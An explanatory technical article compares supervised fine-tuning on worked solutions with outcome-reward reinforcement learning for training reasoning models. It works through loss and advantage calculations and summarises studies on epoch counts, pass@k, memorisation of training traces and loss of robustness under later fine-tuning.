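# Training reasoning models on human-written solutions or by reinforcement learning: how many epochs, memorisation and hallucination

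## How does training on written solutions differ from training on outcome rewards?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and at every position it gives each possible next token a probability. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict an enormous quantity of existing text. The resulting base model writes fluently and has learned many facts, but it is unreliable on problems that take several steps.

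Developers mainly use two methods to train a base model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce worked solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning (RL) from outcome rewards, the model attempts problems itself, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes SFT followed by RL as common practice wherever a reliable reward is available.

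People often say that SFT produces models that memorise and hallucinate, while RL produces models that reason. To judge this claim, we need to know how each method changes the model's probabilities, which a small problem can show. Ana buys four pens at 3 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get?

### Imitating a written solution

Suppose the training set holds a two-line solution, "4 × 3 = 12" followed by "20 − 12 = 8". SFT feeds the model the problem together with this solution and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Here are some invented but plausible probabilities for the second line, with the penalty for each. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is zero when the model was certain of the token and grows as the probability falls.

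| Target token | Model's probability | Penalty (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| − | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| = | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The penalties add up to 1.60, and that sum is the SFT loss for the line:

SFT loss = −Σ log p(target token | problem, earlier target tokens)

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the probability of writing a whole solution as the product of its token probabilities, so the summed loss is minus the logarithm of that product. In the example, the product is about 0.20, so the model would write exactly this line about one time in five. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it does so more often.

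More than half of the loss comes from the token "20". The model may have given it a low probability only because the line could just as well have opened with "Change:" or "She gets". The token that states the answer contributes less than a quarter of the loss. SFT does not distinguish between wording and arithmetic, and it pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

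The formula conditions on the written solution, so during training the model always continues from that text, even at points where it would itself have gone wrong. When it later works alone, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers in robotics and game playing met the same problem long ago in behaviour cloning, which trains a system to imitate an expert's actions. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, and Jiang and colleagues list among its weaknesses that early errors lead the model into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors.

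An epoch is one full pass over the training set. If the model updates its parameters after every solution, the number of updates equals the number of solutions times the number of epochs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) makes fair comparisons between training runs by keeping the number of updates the same. For example, 51,200 updates can mean one epoch over 51,200 solutions or 16 epochs over 3,200. A model trained for too few epochs doesn't learn the solutions, but one trained for too many fits them and loses some of its other abilities. "Epoch dilemma" is a convenient name for this choice, though not an established term.

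### Rewarding the model's own correct answers

RL from outcome rewards uses only the final answer, 8, without the worked solution. The model makes several attempts at the problem, say eight, which differ because each token is drawn at random. Two attempts end in 8, three in 12 (the model stopped after working out the cost), two in 17 (it charged for only one pen) and one in 32 (it added instead of subtracting).

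With outcome rewards, a program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the reward this way, without scoring intermediate steps. The check has to be mechanical. According to Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 required answers to mathematics problems in a fixed format that a rule could verify, and ran programming answers against test cases.

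The next step turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an attempt did than the model usually does on the same problem. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second large network to estimate "usually". *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with the average reward of the group of attempts, in an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many later studies of reasoning use:

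advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, which is three times the size of the advantage for each wrong one, (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, the advantage would be about +0.58 for each correct attempt and −1.73 for each wrong one.

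Finally, the update raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped produce the answer. An attempt that stopped at 12 contains a correct multiplication, but the update makes that multiplication less likely along with the rest. If one of the two successes reads "4 × 3 = 13, 20 − 13 = 8", its two errors cancel to give the right answer, and the update makes both errors more likely. The method still works because sound steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so their gains accumulate over many attempts,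 while the credit and blame given to irrelevant tokens tend to cancel.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and standard deviation. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the usual software sets the advantages to zero. The problem then doesn't push the model towards a correct answer, and the same is true when all eight attempts succeed. How often a whole group fails depends on the model's skill. At a success rate of 25%, a group of eight fails entirely one time in ten (0.75 to the eighth power). For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that about 18.5% fail entirely at a success rate of 10%, against 0.33% at a success rate of 30%. For groups of eight, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) puts the threshold at a success rate of 8.3%, below which most groups provide no training signal.

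*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the results of training only on 190 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the drift penalty dominated the updates. Training on written solutions doesn't require a mix of right and wrong attempts, and its loss is large precisely when the model would never have found the solution by itself.

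### The two updates side by side

If p is the probability the model gives a token, ∇ log p is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The two methods update the parameters as follows.

SFT: Σ over the target tokens of ∇ log p(target token | problem, earlier target tokens)

RL: Σ over the attempts of advantage × Σ over the attempt's tokens of ∇ log p(sampled token | problem, earlier sampled tokens)

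Training on written solutions (SFT) and training on outcome rewards are closely related. *DeepSeekMath* describes both in terms of a source of text and a coefficient on each token, which is always 1 for SFT. Woodward and colleagues note that, if one ignores the limits on update size, the part of the GRPO loss that comes from the model's correct attempts is the SFT loss computed on those attempts instead of on written solutions.

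*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) and Jiang and colleagues both make the reverse comparison, treating SFT as an unusual form of RL. In the survey's derivation, an output earns a reward only if it matches the written solution exactly, and the reward is larger the less probable the model found that solution. "Four pens cost 12 euros, so Ana gets 8 back" earns nothing because its wording differs from the written solution. I think the analogy is useful mainly for showing how narrow a target imitation sets.

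Three practical differences remain. The first is who wrote the text. In RL, the model being trained writes every attempt. RL researchers call this model the policy, so they call its attempts on-policy data. SFT normally uses text from elsewhere, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), another survey, classes it as off-policy even when an earlier model produced the solutions. However, the source of the text can be changed without changing the rest of the method. *DeepSeekMath* reports training a small model only on correct solutions, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the current one. The two versions did about equally well early on, but continual sampling did clearly better later.

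RL also directly lowers the probability of the particular mistakes the model makes. SFT lowers a mistake's probability only indirectly, because raising one token's probability leaves less for all the others. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises SFT for giving a solution the model has mastered the same coefficient as one it cannot produce at all. This criticism overstates the waste, because ∇ log p shrinks towards zero as a token's probability approaches 1, so mastered text moves the model very little even with the same coefficient.

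The last difference is the amount of information in each example. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that SFT supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while an outcome reward supplies about one bit per attempt (a yes or no). By that count, a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits. SFT supplies far more when solutions are thousands of tokens long, but not when they are very short. For example, the line about Ana's change carries about 2.3 bits (its loss of 1.60, converted to base two), while eight rewards at a 25% success rate carry about 6.5.

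A written solution carries more information than a reward, but much of it may not be useful. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that a solution mixes what matters for the answer with what does not, and that a model must store both. To test this, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems through an add-on with only 13 adjustable numbers, which left almost no room for storage. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL and to 83% with SFT; with 120 adjustable numbers the scores were 95% and 84%. The result fits their account, but the SFT text was also off-policy, which could explain some of the gap. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, offers a similar argument, which he labels speculative, that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, whereas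 most of the bits in a text concern incidental tokens.

### Who writes the solutions

Written solutions can come from humans or models, and the SFT formula is the same for both. A human-written solution is usually a short, tidy derivation, like the two lines about the pens. A reasoning trace is a long solution written by a model, with trials, checks and corrections left in. For the same problem, it might read: "Four pens at 3 euros is 12. Wait, is 3 the price of each pen or of all four? Each, so 12 stands. 20 minus 12 is 8. Check, 12 plus 8 is 20."

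Much of what researchers now call SFT uses reasoning traces. Kopiczko and colleagues explain that developers collect these from stronger models because good traces can run to thousands of tokens and paying people to write them is expensive. Raschka explains that the smaller "distilled" versions of DeepSeek-R1 came from SFT on text that the large model had generated. Woodward and colleagues also used traces from a larger model, and Aphale and Liu had a commercial model write concise ones, with a median length of 518 tokens. None of these experiments can show by itself how human-written solutions affect a model.

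The starting model also varies. Kopiczko and colleagues start from true base models. Woodward and colleagues start from a distilled DeepSeek model, which they call their base model although it had already been through SFT on reasoning traces. A comparison of SFT with RL that starts from such a model measures what each method adds after earlier SFT.

### What the tests count

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because results vary between attempts, careful studies average over several. Kopiczko and colleagues average 16 attempts per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, where a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points.

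Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. It shows what lies within the model's reach, even if unreliably. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

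Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Ana's problem has two correct attempts out of eight. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them include no correct attempt, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while pass@1 is 25%. On real test problems, Chen and colleagues' code-writing model solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. However, lucky guesses inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 68%.

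An out-of-distribution test uses rules, formats or subjects that differ from those in training, and the experimenter chooses how far they differ. *DeepSeekMath* counts every benchmark outside its two training sources as out-of-domain, although these benchmarks also test mathematics. Woodward and colleagues train on machine-generated problems in quantum field theory and test on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers, some of them from other areas of physics.

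Memorisation means fitting the training solutions almost token for token. Kopiczko and colleagues measure it as the share of tokens in those solutions that the model ranks as its top prediction. A model that scores 100% may or may not fail on new problems, so that has to be tested separately.

A hallucination is a confident false statement. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a plausible response with incorrect or fabricated content, which typically occurs when the pretraining text lacked the relevant facts and the model makes up an answer instead of abstaining. Some studies count only errors on questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so that they measure what the model lost in training and not what it never knew.

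## How many epochs are too few, and how many too many?

Recommendations for fine-tuning on worked solutions range from one or two epochs to 32 or more. The best number depends on which gains and losses researchers measure and on the kind of solutions they train on, and both differ between studies.

### Short solutions and the loss of variety

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. People wrote both the problems and the solutions, which take two to eight steps. The researchers fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on 7,500 of the problems for 100 epochs and tested it along the way on the other 1,000. With one attempt per problem, the model's score rose almost steadily throughout, although its loss on the test solutions soon began to climb. With 100 attempts per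 problem, the share it solved at least once peaked within the first few epochs and then fell.

Cobbe and colleagues cared about the 100 attempts because their system used a second network, a verifier, to pick the most promising one, and it could pick a correct solution only if the attempts included one. They therefore trained the model that wrote the attempts for only two epochs. They trained their comparison models, which had to answer in a single attempt, for 20 epochs on the same human-written solutions.

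The developers of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, also kept training after the validation loss, which is the SFT loss on held-out answers, showed overfitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the model overfitted after one epoch, but they trained it for 16 because people preferred the answers of the longer-trained models and a reward model (a network that predicts such preferences) gave them higher scores. The demonstrations came from human writers, but the aim was to follow instructions in general rather than to solve mathematics problems, so the result is mainly a warning against using validation loss to decide when to stop.

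More training can make 100 attempts less useful because it makes them less varied, and the SFT loss contains no term for variety. Suppose half of all good solutions to problems like Ana's start with the cost of the pens ("4 × 3 = 12") and the other half subtract the pens one at a time ("20 − 3 = 17"). In the first epoch, the model can't predict which opening a particular problem will have, so the loss is lowest if it gives each opening 50%. The second epoch repeats the same problems. The training set has only one solution to Ana's problem, which opens with "4 × 3", so the model can lower its loss by moving the probability of that opening towards 100%. Every further epoch pushes the probability in the same direction.

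This near-certainty does harm mainly because it carries over to new problems, including those where the model's most likely answer is wrong. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a test of two problems. One model always gives the same answer to each problem and is right only about the first, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another model answers each problem correctly one time in ten, so its pass@1 is only 10%, but its score passes 50% at seven attempts and is close to 100% at fifty. On a single problem, a higher chance of success per attempt always means a higher pass@k, so pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises only if training makes success more likely on some problems and less likely on others.

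To see whether this happens in practice, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, on 12,000 problems from MATH. In some runs they trained the model to produce only the answer, and in others to produce the worked solution that comes with each problem.

| Training target | Epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | – | 65.2% |
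| Answer only | 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | – | 44.5% |
| Worked solution | 1 | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% | – |
| Worked solution | 3 | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% | – |
| Worked solution | 5 | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% | – |

With bare answers, three extra epochs raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by 21 points. With worked solutions, pass@64 rose until the third epoch and then fell by less than a point, about as much as chance could explain. The difference makes sense because many different texts lead to the same answer, and a model can become fixed on one way of writing a solution yet still reach various answers when its steps vary. With worked solutions, the model's confidence in its most frequent final answer grew much less over the epochs than it did with bare answers. However, five epochs is a short run, and Cobbe and colleagues trained for 100.

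As a remedy, the same team changed the loss so that a problem almost stops influencing training once the model would probably solve it within a chosen number of attempts. With worked solutions and a target of 64 attempts, the new loss raised pass@64 after five epochs from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%, which shows that the trade-off is real.

Long training has other drawbacks that single-attempt accuracy doesn't reveal. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the similar Llama-3.1-8B for ten epochs on MetaMathQA, a synthetic collection based on GSM8K and MATH. Between the third and tenth epochs, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 75.6% to 76.4%, while perplexity on the reference solutions, which measures how improbable the model finds them, rose to about four and a half times its earlier level.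 Average accuracy on six other collections of problems fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. When the researchers added a harmless opening sentence such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together", the model from the third epoch lost 1.5 points on average and the one from the tenth lost 4. The later model also solved fewer problems when it had three or more attempts, and sampling its tokens more randomly didn't close the gap. These differences are small and come from two checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run, but they all favour the earlier checkpoint.

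In a related run, the best epoch depended almost entirely on the measure used. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution problems was highest after epoch 1, validation perplexity was lowest after epoch 2, and validation accuracy was highest after epoch 9. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs.

Recent work on other kinds of short answers supports similar numbers. For programming tasks, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that validation loss reached its minimum before the third epoch on all three benchmarks, and that the epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best for pass@100. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers practical tasks such as customer support, puts the best stopping point at about two epochs. After that, scores on the trained task stopped improving, and in about half the cases the model became worse at following general instructions.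 In one steep decline, an eight-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. New examples also helped more than repeats. For the same total number of example passes, training on 10,000 examples gave a lower validation loss than training on 5,000 in all 12 comparisons.

### Repetition with long reasoning traces

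These results suggest training for two or three epochs and, if more training is possible, collecting more solutions rather than adding epochs. For long reasoning traces, however, Kopiczko and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

They trained three base models on traces from stronger models, covering mathematics, programming and general conversation. Each run had at most 51,200 updates, each on one trace. They started every run from the base model, with its own schedule for the learning rate (the size of each update), rather than taking checkpoints from one long run. For each model they chose the peak learning rate that worked best for a single pass over 51,200 traces, so any bias in the comparison favoured the single pass. The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, for the runs with all 51,200 updates. The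 last column gives token accuracy, their measure of memorisation.

| Epochs | Different traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Token accuracy (Olmo3-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
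| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

For Olmo3-7B, training for 16 epochs on 3,200 traces more than doubled the score from one epoch on 51,200 traces, and the score then stayed flat up to 128 epochs. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 epochs and lost about seven points by 128. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three, peaked at 8 epochs and ended not far above its score after one. Too many epochs can therefore hurt here too, but the harm starts later than with short solutions and depends on the model.

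The column on the right shows the basis for the stopping rule that Kopiczko and colleagues propose. Token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly on the number of traces, and benchmark scores stopped rising once it came close to 100%. The smallest model reached that point soonest and also peaked soonest. Qwen3-4B scored best at a token accuracy of 96.1% and Qwen3-8B at 97.7%, so it is safer to stop slightly short of complete memorisation. Token accuracy can't predict whether scores will then fall, though, since all three models reached 100% and only two of them declined.

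Validation loss would have been a poor guide to how many epochs to train for, because in Olmo3-7B it rose substantially with more epochs while benchmark accuracy improved. Validation loss measures how well the model predicts the exact words of held-out traces, and a model that has settled into its own way of reasoning can predict those words badly and still reach correct answers.

The fixed number of updates limits what this experiment can show about how often to repeat an existing dataset, because every doubling of the epochs halves the number of traces. The decline of Qwen3-4B could therefore come from too much repetition or too little material. Another experiment in the same paper allows comparisons with the same number of traces. Olmo3-7B, trained on mathematics traces from a larger model, scored 10.6% after one epoch on 6,400 traces and 24.1% after four. With 3,200 traces, going from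 two epochs to eight raised the score from 17.3% to 33.3%, and with 800 traces, going from 8 to 32 raised it from 25.4% to 30.1%. More traces also helped when the number of epochs was fixed at 16, with the score rising from 26.1% with 400 traces to 35.5% with 1,600.

### How much of the gain is learning to finish

The experimenters cut off each attempt at 30,000 tokens, and a model can't score on a question if it hasn't reached an answer by then. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its attempts within that limit after one epoch, and about 89% after 32 epochs. A breakdown for GPQA, with 792 attempts per model, shows how much this matters.

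| Epochs | Finished attempts | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy on GPQA tripled overall but didn't improve among finished attempts, so most of the gain seems to have come from finishing more often. The comparison among finished attempts probably understates the benefit of more epochs a little, because the single-epoch model probably finished mainly the easier questions, while the model with 16 epochs was nearly as accurate on almost all of them. The overall gap, however, partly reflects GPQA's format, which has four options per question, so even random guesses earn some marks. If the single-epoch model had guessed at random whenever it ran out of space, it would have scored about 31%, and the gap would have shrunk from 27 points to about 10. Guessing hardly helps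 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but the paper doesn't break down its AIME results by whether the model finished.

Another result suggests that the models were learning a way of working more than mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B separately on traces that ended in correct answers and traces that ended in wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct traces. The wrong traces probably came from harder problems, which may have made up for their errors. Even so, the model trained on them can't have improved by learning their final answers, because those answers were wrong.

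Why repetition teaches a model to finish remains unexplained. A run of 51,200 updates, with one trace per update, includes 51,200 endings whether or not the traces repeat, so the number of endings can't be the reason. Perhaps the same sharpening that reduces variety in short solutions also keeps the model from going astray in long ones, though none of these studies tested this. If every token carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of the model going astray for good, it would complete a 200-token solution 82% of the time and a 5,000-token trace less than 1% of the time. If the risk fell to one in ten thousand, these figures would rise to 98% and 61%. Real traces contain corrections, so few slips are final, but a small gain in certainty should still matter much more in a long text than in a short one.

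This might also explain why pass@k behaved so differently than on GSM8K. In Olmo3-7B it rose with accuracy, from 40.1% after one epoch to 71.5% after 128 (with 16 attempts on AIME and 4 on GPQA). Any loss of variety was too small to cancel the benefit of more finished attempts. Nobody measured pass@100, where Cobbe and colleagues had seen the decline.

### The early dip

A model can also look bad because the experimenter tested it too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces with correct answers. Their standard run lasted eight epochs of 80 updates each, or 640 updates in total, with 256 traces per update. They tested the checkpoints on mathematics and on subjects that the training data didn't cover. Here are some averages over three runs with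 Qwen3-14B. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Updates | Epochs | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Mean length of MATH-500 answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,100 |
| 20 | ¼ | 68.2% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 22,700 |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 6,700 |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 5,400 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 5,300 |

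After 20 updates, the model did worse than before training on all three tests, and its answers were twenty times as long. It had learned to reason at length but not yet to reach a conclusion. In one geometry problem examined by Ren and colleagues, an early checkpoint repeatedly detected that its approach was failing but never switched to another, and it ran out of space. The final checkpoint made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

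The model's mathematics score recovered within the first epoch, while its IFEval score took about four epochs to return to its starting level. An experimenter who stopped after one epoch would conclude that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, but after eight epochs would conclude that it had helped slightly. With a learning rate five times lower, the damage lasted longer, and the IFEval score was still 41.6% after two epochs.

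The dip came when the model had seen a quarter of the traces and none of them twice, so repetition did not cause it. The model had received too few updates. This is a reason to be careful with epoch counts in general, because the number of updates per epoch varies widely. One epoch meant 80 updates for Ren and colleagues and 51,200 for the longest single pass of Kopiczko and colleagues, who used one trace per update.

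However, repetition itself helped. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 traces with one pass over 20,000, both with 640 updates of 32 traces. The model trained on repeated traces scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, against 48.0% for the single pass, 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA, and 63.4% against 59.8% on IFEval. The single pass did better only on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, with 75.2% against 72.6%. These results, from a larger model and different data, confirm another team's finding that repetition helps. The standard run, with eight passes over all 20,000 traces, did better still on most tests, but processed eight times as many traces as either of the others.

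To find out when training becomes excessive, the team ran four schedules on the same model and data, each adding one harsher setting to the last. The first was the standard run, in which the learning rate decays towards zero. The second doubled the length to 16 epochs, and performance on most tests held steady or kept improving. The third kept the learning rate constant, and some scores outside mathematics fell late in the run. The fourth also doubled the learning rate. Performance then dropped broadly, even on mathematics, and the answers began to lengthen again. Training for 16 epochs therefore did broad harm only when the learning rate was both high and constant. The experiment covers one model with 14 billion parameters, and it didn't test a high learning rate that decays.

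### Damage that shows only after further training

Everything so far concerns the model at the end of SFT. Developers often train it further, and people who download it may fine-tune it for their own purposes. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether repetition makes a model less able to withstand this further training.

Sheikh started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained it on its own correct solutions to competition problems, so that the training would teach it nothing new. One model saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and a second saw 4,480 solutions once each, in the same number of updates. Both solved about 95% of 221 held-out problems, as the base model had. Sheikh then gave each model one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning on 8,544 everyday requests unrelated to mathematics. Afterwards, the model that had seen each solution once still solved 94.8% of the problems,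 while the model trained on repeated solutions solved 86.0%. In a harsher test, with 20 updates at three times the learning rate, the first of these solved 94.7% and the second 59.3%.

The two models differ in the number of problems as well as in repetition, and a third model separates the two factors. It was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, and as many times, but with a different correct solution each time. After the instruction tuning it was at 95.0%. The harm therefore came from repeating the same texts, not from the small number of problems.

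Sheikh also checked whether overconfidence could explain the damage. Repetition had raised the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. But when he sharpened another model's predictions three-quarters as much without repeating any text, that model survived both of his harsh tests. Something else about the repeated texts seems to matter, but he doesn't identify it.

Five updates on new problems, using 160 examples in all, restored almost all of the lost accuracy, so the later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. Mixing a small share of the original solutions into a gentler later stage prevented the loss. On the nine-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint after about three passes was unharmed, though on two other models three passes were enough to cause a break in one of the harsh tests. The loss ranged from 13 to 61 points under the same harsh treatment. All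 the training used small add-on adapters, and nobody has repeated the test with full fine-tuning.

### Why the results disagree

Old and new experiments differ in several ways at once, and only some of these differences have had a test of their own.

The choice of metric affects how many epochs seem best. Cobbe and colleagues obtained their two curves from the same training run, and Chen, Raventós and colleagues scored the same checkpoints with different numbers of attempts, so only the metric can explain why one score rose while the other fell. A researcher who scores models on one attempt per problem will generally favour more epochs than one who allows a hundred.

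The effect of a given number of epochs also depends on the learning rate, so an epoch count means very little without one. Besides the four schedules that Ren and colleagues tested, Ruan and colleagues compared five learning rates. At the lowest rate, ten epochs were not enough for the model to memorise its training solutions. At high rates, perplexity on test solutions soon began to rise. A rate in between delayed the rise, but after 20 epochs perplexity was as high as with a rate ten times greater.

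Model size matters, but it can't explain the contrast between 2021 and 2026. When Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on identical traces, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or even got worse after eight epochs and still wrote overlong answers. But the GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned was almost as large as Olmo3-7B. Fine-tuning had to teach that older model a skill, whereas it mainly trains the newer models to use one they already have. The GPT-3 model solved about 21% of GSM8K after fine-tuning, while Qwen3-8B-Base solves 77% of the much harder MATH-500 without any.

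Sheikh taught his model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a fixed number of tokens, which it could do only 0.2% of the time at the start. Repetition hurt the learning of this new procedure from the start. After the same number of updates, the model trained on repeated solutions reached 37.9%, while the one trained on fresh solutions to many different problems reached 66.3%. If this holds more widely, repetition is good for bringing out what a model learned in pretraining but poor for teaching it something new. So far the evidence comes from a single artificial task.

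The remaining difference is in the solutions themselves. The older experiments used short solutions written by people and the newer ones used long traces written by models, so author and length changed together. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) comes closest to testing the format alone. It compares 64 epochs over 6,000 solutions with one epoch over 384,000, using full and compressed reasoning, on two models with three billion parameters. Compressed reasoning depended more on fresh data than full reasoning did. With one compressed form, 64 epochs over the 6,000 solutions gave better results than one epoch over the same solutions, but with another they gave worse results. Format is therefore probably part of the explanation. It is harder to tell whether the author matters. Ren and colleagues saw little or no recovery from the early dip with short human-written solutions, but those solutions also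 differed from the traces in length and quality.

### What to monitor

For short solutions, two or three epochs are a sensible first try, and more may be worthwhile if the model will give only one answer per problem. For a few thousand long traces, 8 to 16 epochs with a decaying learning rate are a better start, closer to 8 for small models. Either starting point then has to be adjusted based on measured results.

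The most informative check, and the most laborious, is to have the model solve held-out problems at several checkpoints and record how many answers are correct, how many are finished, and how long they are. If the main problem is unfinished answers, the model probably needs more training. If answers that had become shorter begin to lengthen again while scores fall, it has probably had too much training, or the learning rate is too high. Token accuracy on the training solutions takes little compute to measure and indicates when further epochs will add little.

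Validation loss is a less reliable guide to when to stop training than people usually assume. Stopping by validation loss worked well for pass@100 in programming, but it would have ended training far too early for InstructGPT and Olmo3-7B. Ruan and colleagues suggest using it as a limit, by taking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those with acceptable perplexity. They also found that averaging the parameters from the third and tenth epochs produced a model that scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the out-of-distribution problems, better than either checkpoint alone.

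Some tests depend on how the model will be used. Anyone who plans to draw many attempts per problem, either to pick the best one or to provide training data for RL, should measure pass@k at a similar k. Anyone who expects the model to be fine-tuned further should briefly fine-tune a copy and test it. If the first stage has to revisit the same problems many times, sampling several correct solutions to each is worthwhile, which in Sheikh's experiments took eight per problem.

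## Does a model trained on solutions memorise them instead of learning to reason?

A model trained with SFT often reproduces its training solutions almost word for word, but that doesn't imply that it fails when a problem changes. Olmo3-7B, for example, did best on new problems after it had memorised its training traces completely. People who say that SFT memorises usually mean both that the model copies its training solutions and that it fails on changed problems.

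### Copying a solution after learning to solve the problem

*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) uses a GSM8K training problem to illustrate three kinds of answer. In the problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The written solution calculates 48 / 2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72. One answer reaches 72 in different words, another doubles 48 before halving it and ends at 144, and the third repeats the written solution exactly.

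Two models can both end training by repeating the same solution to the Natalia problem, even if one could already reach 72 in its own words before it began to copy and the other kept answering 144 until it had memorised the text. If they are then given a new problem, in which someone sells 60 clips in one month and a third as many in the next, the first model will probably succeed and the second probably won't.

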